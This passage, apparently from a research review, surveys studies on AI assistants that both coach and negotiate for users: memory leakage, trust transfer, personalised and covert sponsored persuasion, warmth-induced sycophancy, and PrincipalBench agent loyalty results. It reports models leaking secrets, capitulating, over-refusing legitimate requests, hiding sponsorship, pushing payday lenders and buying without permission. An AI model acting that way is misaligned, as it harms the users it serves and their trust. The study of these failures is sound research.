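The experiment tested OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and the small Llama 3 8B, using only one training method, supervised fine-tuning. Large companies train their models in many stages and can include training in discretion. The experiment is a good reason to retest a negotiator's discretion after training the same model to coach, but it is weak evidence about how a particular product will behave.

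### Dividing the memory

Assistants often give the model everything they remember as one long list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead sorted the memories under headings such as health, finance and employment, and let the sorting model add more. On *PersistBench*, leakage fell in all seven models they tested, by 8.8 percentage points on average, and the models became slightly better at using relevant memories.

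Stronger restrictions cut leakage further but usually made the assistant less useful. The last four rows below are from MemJoin, using the memory system A-Mem.

| Remedy | Tested by | Leakage | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort memories under flexible headings | Hannoon and colleagues | Down 8.8 points | Failure to use relevant memories fell from 23.3% to 20.7% |
| Supply only memories that resemble the question | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2% to 24.4% | The same failure rose from 23.3% to 71.3% |
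| Tell the model to protect privacy | Yang and colleagues | 13.9% to 13.2% | Tasks completed stayed at 20.2% |
| Mask personal details | Yang and colleagues | 13.9% to 0% | Tasks completed fell from 20.2% to 5.2% |
| Supply only one record | Yang and colleagues | 13.9% to 0% | Tasks completed fell from 20.1% to 13.2% |
| Have a second model edit the answer | Yang and colleagues | 13.9% to 0% | Tasks completed rose from 20.1% to 27.8% |

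The last remedy, in which a second model edits the text, looks best, but success rose mainly on tasks that counted leaving out private details as part of success. Tasks that depended on content showed no similar gain. The second model also had information about what each task permitted, and a real product would need a source for this information. Editing the text also doesn't remove hints given by the size of an offer.

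More basically, sorting by subject does not separate what the employee told a coach from what she told a negotiator. Her minimum salary, her target and her fear of arguing with her manager would all be filed under employment or finance, the same headings a salary negotiator would use. Sorting could keep her panic attacks out of the negotiation. However, the model still has access to all of the memories and must select which to use.

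### Checking permission first

In *Authorization Before Context*, Liu (2026) proposes a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. The system labels each fact it remembers with an audience, meaning the people present when it recorded the fact. It later gives the model that fact only if everyone who can see the current conversation belongs to that audience.

The employee was alone with the coach when she gave her minimum, so A contains only her. When she talks privately to the advisor, V also contains only her, so the advisor receives the figure. When the negotiator writes to her employer, V contains both her and the employer. The employer is not in A, so the model doesn't receive the figure and can't state it, hint at it or combine it with other facts.

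In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact got through. Liu notes that the rule guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software applies the rule correctly. The approach also assumes that the system can identify who is in the conversation. When it cannot do so reliably, it treats the conversation as public.

Liu did not measure usefulness and accepts that the rule blocks more than it needs to. The negotiator would have to bargain without knowing the employee's minimum, and it could not mention the project that saved $200,000 if she had told only the coach about it. If a summary mixes facts from conversations with different audiences, Liu's system shows it only to the owner.

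A provider could recover some of this usefulness by letting the employee release particular facts and by having the negotiator consult her privately before refusing a final offer. Liu tested neither. The rule also separates people rather than roles, so her minimum can still influence the advisor. If the advisor privately recommends asking for $88,000 because she would accept $80,000, and she gives that target to the negotiator, the opening offer will reflect her minimum even though the negotiator had no access to it.

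### From real coaching to a real negotiation

None of these studies follows a person from coaching into a negotiation. The users in the memory benchmarks are invented, and their memories are mostly clear and consistent. A real employee might say $80,000 after a bad day and $90,000 a week later, and the system would have to decide which figure to use. The models in *CIMemories* and MemJoin also wrote only a single message or answer, whereas an employer in a real negotiation can reply, ask why and press for more.

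The benchmarks count disclosures but don't measure how much pay people lose because of them. An employer might ignore a leaked detail, while a small hint could cost the employee thousands of dollars. A better test would recruit people who had spent weeks with an AI coach and have the same system negotiate their pay, with access to the coaching conversations in a random half of cases. Researchers could then compare how accurately the other side guessed the lowest pay each person would accept, and how much each person earned. They might find that access helps people on balance.

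## Whether trust earned in one role lowers a user's guard in another

The employee's trust can carry over from the coach to the negotiator, just as her secrets can. Suppose that after weeks of helpful conversations about work, the system tells her that $84,000 is a fair offer and asks whether to accept it. She would probably look up what similar jobs pay if a stranger told her this, but she may accept without checking because the system helped her through a bad month.

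### Four steps from support to a bad deal

People who worry about this have a chain of events in mind:

1. The coach supports her, and she comes to trust it.
2. Because she trusts it, she checks its recommendations less.
3. Because it knows her, it can use the arguments most likely to move her.
4. It recommends a deal, or makes one for her, and she goes along with it.

Some of the steps could do harm on their own. A system that knew a great deal about a user might persuade her even if she didn't much trust it, and a system she trusted completely could persuade her with weak arguments.

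Checking an AI's recommendations less can sometimes benefit a user. In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 100 recommendations are bad. Before any coaching, a user accepts half of the bad ones and rejects a fifth of the good ones, so she accepts 10 bad recommendations and rejects 16 good ones. If trust leads her to accept 80% of the bad ones and 95% of the good ones, she accepts 16 bad ones and rejects only 4 good ones. She makes fewer mistakes in total, but she is worse off if accepting a bad recommendation harms her more than twice as much as rejecting a good one. An experiment that only counts how often people agree with an AI can't show whether trust has left them better or worse off.

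The first step also combines two kinds of trust. Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Collective Voice*, distinguish emotional trust, the sense of being understood and supported, from epistemic trust, a readiness to rely on the guidance. The employee might find her coach comforting and still doubt that it knows what her job pays. The chain holds only if emotional trust turns into trust in the system's accuracy.

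Persuasion, which also differs from manipulation, means influencing someone's choice, and much of it is harmless. Manipulation here means influence that depends on something the person would object to if she knew about it, such as a hidden motive or deliberate pressure on a weakness. Telling a user that an offer includes the day at home she wanted is persuasion. Reminding her that accepting would spare her an argument could be considerate, or it could be manipulation if the provider earns money only from completed deals and the system is using her dread of conflict to get one. The words might be the same in both cases, so a transcript won't always show which it was.

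### From feeling supported to trusting the advice

Choi and colleagues tested the first step with 26 people who had eating disorders. Participants used two chatbots for ten days each and then compared them. The chatbots gave similar guidance, but one spoke as someone who had recovered from an eating disorder and the other as an ordinary mentor.

| Which chatbot was stronger on | "Recovered" chatbot | Ordinary mentor | No difference |
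|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Information | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |

Most people felt closer to the "recovered" chatbot, but only seven trusted it more. For some, feeling closer led them to trust its information. One participant told the chatbot that its advice felt more genuine because it came from experience, although it had no such experience and she knew she was talking to an AI. Another trusted it less because it kept insisting that it had been through exactly the same things. Several people found it comforting but would not rely on it for expert information.

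Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, gave 13 people three versions of a fitness coach that differed only in how much empathy they expressed. Over six weeks, participants struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet their intention to follow the coach's advice grew faster with the most empathetic version. The study relies on people's own reports, which may miss some of the effect, and with only 13 participants the result could easily be due to chance. It is still a reason to measure what people do as well as what they say about their trust.

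Neither study followed people who had chosen to confide in an AI for their own reasons. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, describes users who came to trust a companion's judgement, and in some cases to depend on it for advice, after it had repeatedly supported them. One user planned to return for more support because earlier advice had been useful, which is a sensible reason. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this trust came from the support and how much from good advice.

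### Choosing an AI to confide in

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments on whom people want to talk to. In them, 944 people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

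The gap is weaker evidence than it seems that support from an AI makes people want more of it. About 68% of the AI group already preferred the AI before the conversation, and talking to it hardly changed that share. In the human group, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and liked it better than they had expected, at least compared with the AI.

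A month-long study that Shi, Fang and colleagues ran with OpenAI gives clearer evidence of a shift towards AI. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Overall, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). The change depended on what they had talked about.

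| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before | Would choose an AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Getting used to the product can't explain this, because the non-personal group used it just as regularly. Talking about personal matters seems to have made people more willing to do so again, which supports the first half of step 1.

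However, wanting to confide in a system is different from believing its recommendations. In the surveys before the five-minute conversations, people's choice of partner depended most on who they thought would be supportive and wouldn't judge them, and much less on who they thought gave better advice. So the employee may have picked her coach because it was kind, without considering whether it would give good salary advice.

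The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues is a little more relevant to advice. After a week of conversations with a chatbot, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert in the subject. Giving the chatbot information about the participants did not change how comfortable they were. But someone who is comfortable asking a chatbot for advice because it is always available and never impatient may still check the answer.

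### Whether trust carries over and checking stops

None of these experiments counted how often people checked what a system told them, so step 2 has the least direct evidence. Weeks of coaching could also raise the employee's guard, because she has seen the system make mistakes and may know better than a new user when to doubt it.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes pass from one AI system to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions also used a chatbot that was not designed for companionship. Their views of their own companion predicted their views of the new chatbot from the first week, and their responses to the two became more alike from the third week. Some of this may reflect personality, since a person who warms to one chatbot will probably warm to another. If trust does spread this easily, the effect is not specific to products that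 combine roles, and an employee who trusts her coach might be just as trusting towards another company's negotiator.

### Arguments fitted to the person

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested step 3 with 240 people who had invested in shares before. Participants ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and then ranked them again. The companies were real but anonymous, and the researchers chose them so that any ranking was defensible.

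The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied every reply to facts about them from a questionnaire, such as their job, income, age and values. Separately, for half the participants, it matched its tone to their personality. The evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

| Change to the AI | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
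|---|---|---|
| Used personal facts | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Matched their personality | 40.8% | 53.3% |

The effect of personal facts is unlikely to be due to chance. The effect of matching personality was weaker and was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Personal facts also moved people towards the AI's ranking, by roughly one extra swap of neighbouring companies for every four people, but did not measurably change how likely people said they were to invest in the AI's favourite.

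Participants noticed that the AI was using facts about them and felt more influenced by it, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. The AI therefore seems to have changed people's decisions without first earning more of their trust, so step 3 may not need steps 1 and 2. In an exploratory analysis, people with less investment experience appeared easier to sway. The same may be true of employees who rarely negotiate.

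The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking of investments without regard to the person, so the AI would have used the same age and income to argue for the opposite order. Linking an investment to these details still sounds like good advice. An AI negotiator could similarly cite the employee's rent as a reason to accept $84,000 today or to hold out for $95,000.

The wider evidence on personalised persuasion is mixed. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which political messages written for a particular profile persuaded people no better than generic ones, and others in which a model's training and instructions affected its persuasiveness more than information about the person did. A pay negotiation may leave more room for personal arguments than politics does, because someone's savings and rent affect which offers they should accept. The questionnaire in this experiment covered nothing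 like a fear of conflict or a history of panic attacks, so we don't know whether using such confidences would persuade people more than using ordinary facts.

### The sponsored books

The largest of these steering tests was also the least relevant to trust. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

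The task had five versions. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The third column shows how accurately they picked out the sponsored books, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
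| Chat, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The search page did little better than that, and replacing it with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference. The big increase came from the instruction to persuade, and it was similar for all five models. (Whether models favour sponsors without such an instruction is a separate question.)

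The labels and warning had a small effect at most. The drop in the share of people choosing a promoted book, from 61.2% to 55.5%, was not statistically significant, though given the margin of error, the true drop could be up to about 12 points. The two groups also came from separate experiments a few weeks apart. Even so, more than half of the people who knew the chatbot was promoting certain books chose one of them.

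The last row is the clearest case of manipulation, because the models' aim was hidden. Concealment made the models less persuasive, but they still influenced many more people than neutral placement did, and few people noticed.

The models seldom invented facts. They praised the sponsored books almost every time, but praise did not predict which conversations ended in a sponsored choice. The best predictors were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the readers' choices. Still, a negotiator aiming for a quick settlement could push the $84,000 offer without praising it, by dwelling on what might go wrong if the employee holds out.

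Salvi and colleagues also offered each person $1 instead of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. They take this as a sign that the models had really convinced people. A simpler explanation is that sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were probably about as good as the alternatives. People steered toward them would then have lost little, far less than an employee steered into a poor settlement.

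After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels from the start.

The experiment shows that step 4 can happen without the first three. No participant had used the chatbot before, and it knew only what they told it while shopping. This makes the general danger of steering look greater, but it weakens the case that coaching lowers people's guard. In the group whose model simply tried to persuade them, only 22.3% reported any steering, so weeks of coaching can't make people much less likely to notice it. Trust could still lead more of them to take the suggestion, or to take it when thousands of dollars are at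 stake.

### Whether a warmer model gives worse advice

The problem described so far is how readily people accept advice, which could arise even if the advice were accurate. Training a model to be a good coach might also make its advice worse, in which case the employee would be checking less carefully at a time when the advice needs closer scrutiny.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) was the first detailed report of this effect. The final version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge,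 common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 7.4 |
| With a statement that the user is sad | 11.9 |
| With a wrong answer that the user believes | 11.0 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task, so these are large increases. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase for any of the four sets of questions. This pattern is worrying for a combined assistant because people often express sadness and mistaken beliefs about themselves to a coach.

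To test whether any extra training would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the original models, and sometimes better. Telling a model to be warm, without training it, also increased errors, but by less and not as consistently.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the cause. They repeated the training with nearly ten times as many conversations and added a neutral version that kept the original replies. That version also got worse, often by more than the warm one. A small Llama model solved 39% of school mathematics problems before training, 25% after neutral training and 41% after warm training. The researchers conclude that the main problem is training a model on casual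 conversation and then testing it on something else.

Most of the losses shrank or disappeared when the training examples resembled the tests, even with warm replies. But warm training lowered the honesty scores of all three models by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. All three did better on this test when they were trained to be warm only on emotional topics and direct or firm elsewhere. So the reply weakens the claim that warmth makes models worse at everything, but not the concern that a model that is warm all the time becomes less honest under pressure.

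The two papers have different implications for a provider. If warmth causes the problem, the advisor should not share a model with a warm coach. If the training data causes it, one model could do both jobs, as long as it is trained for both and learns when to be firm. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues did not solve flattery, however. Even with their best instructions, GPT-4o mini gave the answer that pleased the user in 89% of cases on a test designed to elicit such answers, and the small Llama model did so in 77%.

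Both papers tested small or older models, and large companies have more elaborate training methods. Ibrahim and colleagues also mainly used questions with a known right answer. The question of what to ask for in a pay review has no such answer, so a model has more room to agree with the user, and the agreement is harder to notice.

### An experiment on the whole chain

No published experiment appears to test all four steps together. Such an experiment would need to separate the effects of trust in the coach, trust in AI generally, and what the system knows.

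Researchers could first give all participants a questionnaire about their circumstances and worries. For a month, half would then get daily coaching from an assistant, while the other half used the same assistant for non-personal tasks. Afterwards, everyone would bargain for real money with help from an AI advisor. For a random half of each group, the advisor would be the assistant they already knew. For the rest, it would be the same model with a new name and appearance, to keep the quality of the advice the same. A random half of the advisors would also receive their user's questionnaire answers.

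Most of the advisor's recommendations would be good, but the researchers would plant a few bad ones. Participants could check market prices on a free page before deciding, and the researchers would measure checking directly by recording who opened it. The good recommendations would let them test whether trust also helped people.

The interaction formula also applies here, where the harm is accepting a planted bad recommendation, A is a month of coaching, and B is getting advice from the familiar assistant. If I is positive, coaching and familiarity together make people accept more bad advice than their separate effects would predict. If coaching increases acceptance of bad advice equally for familiar and unfamiliar assistants, I is zero, and splitting the roles between two products would not protect users. If the extra harm appears only when the advisor has the questionnaire, the cause is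 the advisor's knowledge rather than the user's trust.

Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need about 3,200 people. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about 10 points between two groups. The interaction formula compares two such differences, so the experiment would need about twice as many people in each of its four groups. In the month-long study with OpenAI, 2,539 people enrolled and only 981 remained in the final analysis. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 8,300 people. Few universities run studies that large, but 8,300 is a small number for a company with millions of users, which could also test smaller changes to a product it already runs.

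A cheaper study could add two or three weeks of coaching before the book-choosing task. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could either strengthen a model's influence or make people more sceptical. But people may be more careful with a salary than with a book, so this study would not settle what happens in a pay negotiation.

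## Whom the system serves when interests diverge

An employee who trusts the system and accepts whatever it arranges will still do well if it puts her first, but her employer and the system's provider may prefer that it didn't. The employer talks to the negotiator directly and can press it for concessions. The provider writes the system's instructions and may earn more from one outcome than from another.

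### An employer who presses

An assistant that only gives advice can please the person it is talking to while serving its user, because they are the same person. A negotiator often has to disappoint the person it is talking to in order to serve its user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, a test built around this difference.

In each PrincipalBench test, an agent gets a private brief from its principal with a task, facts to withhold, and limits and positions to maintain. Another model plays the counterparty, who may probe, flatter or invent a deadline. The principal can also make requests of the agent. The tests cover six kinds of failure, shown here with examples from the salary negotiation.

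| Failure | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | States a fact it should withhold | Tells the employer she would accept $80,000 |
| Capitulation | Gives up a position under pressure | Drops from $95,000 to $84,000 because the offer "expires at five" |
| Posture | Weakens her standing without stating a particular fact | Says she is keen to get this settled |
| Authoring | Puts the leak or concession into a document | Drafts an email that mentions her minimum |
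| Moderation | Reveals someone else's confidence | Names the colleague who told her what they earn |
| Over-refusal | Declines a legitimate request out of excessive caution | Won't summarise her own notes for her |

Without the last kind, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

One short exchange can contain several failures. In Li and Shi's example, a woman asking $15,000 for a used car tells her agent that her minimum is $12,000 and that it should walk away below $11,500. She also tells it not to reveal her minimum or that she is motivated to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the agent answers $12,000, which is leakage. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash and mentions two other cars to see that afternoon. The agent replies that $11,500 works and that the seller is "pretty motivated". It has given in to a deadline, accepted less than her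 minimum and signaled to the buyer that pressure is likely to work.

The leak probably made the other failures easier, since a buyer who knows the minimum can bid just below it. The brief is also ambiguous, because $11,500 is below the seller's minimum but not below her walk-away price, so a careful agent would have asked her. An agent that refused to discuss price at all would have avoided every failure in this exchange, but the same caution might lead it to refuse to email the seller a summary of her own notes about the car.

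Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of these tests under three sets of instructions, and repeated the whole exercise five times. Nine models failed in 19.5% of trials or fewer. GLM-4.6 failed in 46.0%, GPT-5 mini in 53.6%, GPT-5 in 71.1% and Qwen3.5-27B in 75.3%.

These three models rarely betrayed their principals to the other side. Most of their failures were refusals to do things they should have done, and this pattern was even clearer on 24 new tests that Li and Shi wrote later as a check.

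| Models | Tests | Over-refused | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine with low failure rates | Original | 14% | 12% |
| The three with high failure rates | Original | 67% | 3% |
| Seven of the nine | New | 9% | 18% |
| The same three | New | 82% | 1% |

A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the three worst models as the safest. A negotiator like this would not reveal the employee's minimum, but it might be of little other use to her.

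None of the 13 models is among the leading models of late 2026. Llama 3.1 70B came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025. The results are also a poor guide to newer models from the same companies, since Qwen3-32B was in the better group but the later Qwen3.5-27B had the highest failure rate.

The counterparties were AI models too, and a human employer might find better ways to apply pressure. Li and Shi also did not test the same models on similar requests without a counterparty, so we can't tell whether three of them refused so often because a counterparty was present or because they were generally cautious.

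Bojie Li, the first author, works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills and handles complaints by phone. The company benefits if people take this problem seriously and if the paper's remedies look good. The paper reports at length how the remedies fell short, which is some reassurance.

### Leaking less or refusing less

The first remedy was a set of seven rules in the agent's instructions. They tell the agent to treat the counterparty as a stranger, to treat the counterparty's credentials and urgency as bargaining tactics, and to keep its offers strictly inside the principal's private limit. They also tell it to decline questions without naming what it is withholding, because "I can't discuss that" reveals less than "I can't discuss her minimum".

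The rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12%, but made no significant difference across the nine better models and made the three over-refusing models worse. The rules also caused a new mistake, in which the agent treated its own principal as the opponent. On 12 tests designed to provoke this, such as a principal asking for help with her self-review, the agent wrongly refused nine times. Labelling each message as coming from the principal or from a third party reduced the wrong refusals to three.

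The second remedy was to train small models to imitate a larger one that was following the rules. The average number of failures in 108 trials fell from 47.8 to 39.2 according to one AI judge, but only from 42.6 to 41.4 according to another. Further rounds of training mostly reduced one kind of failure, leaks or over-refusals, while increasing the other. The small Qwen model leaked least after the second round, with 9 leaks and 35 over-refusals. After the fifth round, it had 19 leaks and 32 over-refusals.

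Li and Shi also tried reinforcement learning, a mixture of two reward schemes, and four times as much training data. None of these produced a model that both rarely leaked and rarely over-refused, and Li and Shi conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The training experiments used only small models. In one run with the rules and the labels, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed none of the 36 tests, which may have been luck but is hard to reconcile with a firm limit. The labels also reduced over-refusal without making leaks more common. A model should be able to avoid both problems, because the employee is the one asking for her notes and her employer is the one asking for her minimum. An agent that reliably knows who is asking can agree to the first request and refuse the second. Harder cases will remain, such as when the employer asks a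 reasonable question about her start date and the answer would also hint at how badly she wants the job.

Anthropic's experience with two of its models shows a different trade-off, which may matter more for combined assistants. Li and Shi report that Claude Opus 4.7's training included practice in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and left that training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals. A combined assistant must be candid with the employee and tough with her employer, and here training for toughness seems to have made the model less candid.

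An agent can also cost its principal money without obviously failing. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an AI agent shopped for a consumer using a written description of that person. Sellers could work out from the dialogue alone how much the consumer would pay, without the agent disclosing it, and their estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true figure.

### A provider with something to sell

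ChatGPT began showing advertisements in early 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. The paper's economic model suggests that such revenue can fund useful service for people who would otherwise get none, while subscribers without ads may pay more for the same service. An employee who can't afford a coach could benefit from the ad-funded service.

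OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows ads below the answer, separate from its text. Experiments on sponsored recommendations test what models do when a company asks them to favour a sponsor, so the results don't describe how ChatGPT handles ads today.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 23 models in charge of a flight-booking service. The instructions encouraged but did not require each model to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

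In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. The last two columns below cover only those cases, and the ranges reflect different users and amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Described the sponsored alternative more favourably | Did not disclose that it was sponsored |
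|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the first two measures and worst on the third. Grok disclosed the most about sponsorship and also pushed hardest to sell. Which model is most loyal to the user therefore depends on the measure used.

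The most serious test involved a user in severe financial trouble. Each model had instructions to promote several named payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of ten models recommended a lender at least 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1% of cases, so a model can generally follow a company's instructions and still refuse to promote something harmful.

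In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models, some of them newer, and two older OpenAI models. The pattern held, but the exact rates are less reliable. For the same replies from the open models, three AI judges gave estimates of 47%, 65% and 71% for the share of sponsored recommendations. Their estimates of how often the models had failed to disclose sponsorship differed even more.

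Not all of this is a malfunction. A human travel agent whose employer wanted to sell certain flights would probably mention them too, and the customer would expect it. The problem is worse when the user thinks the assistant works for her. Someone who has spent weeks confiding in a coach has more reason to make that mistake than someone on an airline's website.

### What the model knows about the user

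On average, the models in the flight experiment recommended the sponsored option to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Maier and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all ten open models, though in seven of them it was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also told GPT-3.5 Turbo the user's exact wealth and the company's commission. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points. Most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, and a user with $500 could not have afforded the sponsored flight. The rate still rose by about 20 points between $5,000 and $200,000.

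These models responded to being asked to favour a sponsor, rather than to the provider's profit as a salesperson on commission might. They then adjusted to what the user could afford, which often protected poorer users, but not always. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 4 Maverick interrupted bookings with a sponsored alternative more often for poorer users than for richer ones.

A coach may know the employee's salary, savings and rent without guessing from her job. If the same tendency carries over, a system under pressure to close deals might push her harder to settle once it learns she could live on $84,000.

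### Changing whom the model represents

A more direct way to study roles is to keep the model and the choices the same and change only whom the model works for. Wadi and Ma did this with an AI shopping agent in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), which Li cites in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). They concluded that the assigned role itself causes sponsorship bias.

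In a similar comparison, Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-4o.

| Whom GPT-4o was to serve | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| No instruction about this | 45% |
| Only the customer | 26% |
| Both equally | 35% |
| Only the company | 47% |

The role clearly affected GPT-4o's behavior, but with no instruction about whom to serve, the model behaved almost exactly as it did when told to serve only the company. Even when told to put the customer first, it recommended the worse deal about a quarter of the time.

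Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested moved in the direction of the instruction, but others reacted less predictably. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recommended sponsored flights more often under nearly every version of the instruction, often over 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning recommended them less often under every version. A provider therefore can't make a system loyal just by writing "you work for the user" in its instructions, and would have to test how that sentence affects its particular model.

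Giving an advisor the power to act can also expose a tendency that advice alone would hide. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested whether 16 models would commit a shopper to a purchase on weak evidence, under instructions that the shopper had delegated the purchase and did not want unnecessary interruptions. The problem was not visible when the researchers asked only for a suggestion. This is partly true by definition, since an advisor can't buy anything, but it means that a good record as an advisor is weak evidence of how the same model will behave with the user's money.

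### Asking for a table first

The best counter-evidence is that users may be able to prevent sponsored steering with one sentence. In the flight experiment, Maier and colleagues added four different requests to the user's message.

| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
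| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The effect is very large for such a small change, and it held for all twelve models. On GPT-4o, the user's request for a table worked much better than the company's instruction to serve only the customer. The three AI judges agreed closely on these results.

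The table may not account for most of the improvement, though. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The least effective request gave the model a new role. With it, two of the open models recommended sponsored flights about as often as before, and a third did so only slightly less often. Asking the model to be loyal seems to work less well than giving it a specific rule that leaves it little discretion.

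Such a rule is easy to write for flights, where a cheaper ticket on a similar schedule is plainly better. The employee could ask for a table of salaries for similar jobs, but she still would not know whether to accept $84,000 or risk holding out. She would also have to know to ask, and asking would be too late if her negotiator was already on the phone.

A table is also only as reliable as the information in it. Agents often search and shop through outside programs, some of which return paid results. This still seems uncommon, as Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 openly accessible servers of this kind. But only 9.3% of the ads they found were explicitly labeled, and 64.9% of the links had hidden destinations, so a model may not be able to tell that there is a commission to warn the user about.

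Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. Without any added request, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that a comparison would not help someone in financial distress, who is in no position to shop around, and that only better safety training would. They did not test this, because they tried the four requests only on flights. A table that compared the cost of a payday loan with that of a credit union loan might well help, but a table of payday lenders alone would only help the user choose between bad options.

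### Steering through the questions

A system could also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks the user before recommending anything. Li tested this with simulated shoppers, each choosing between two products.

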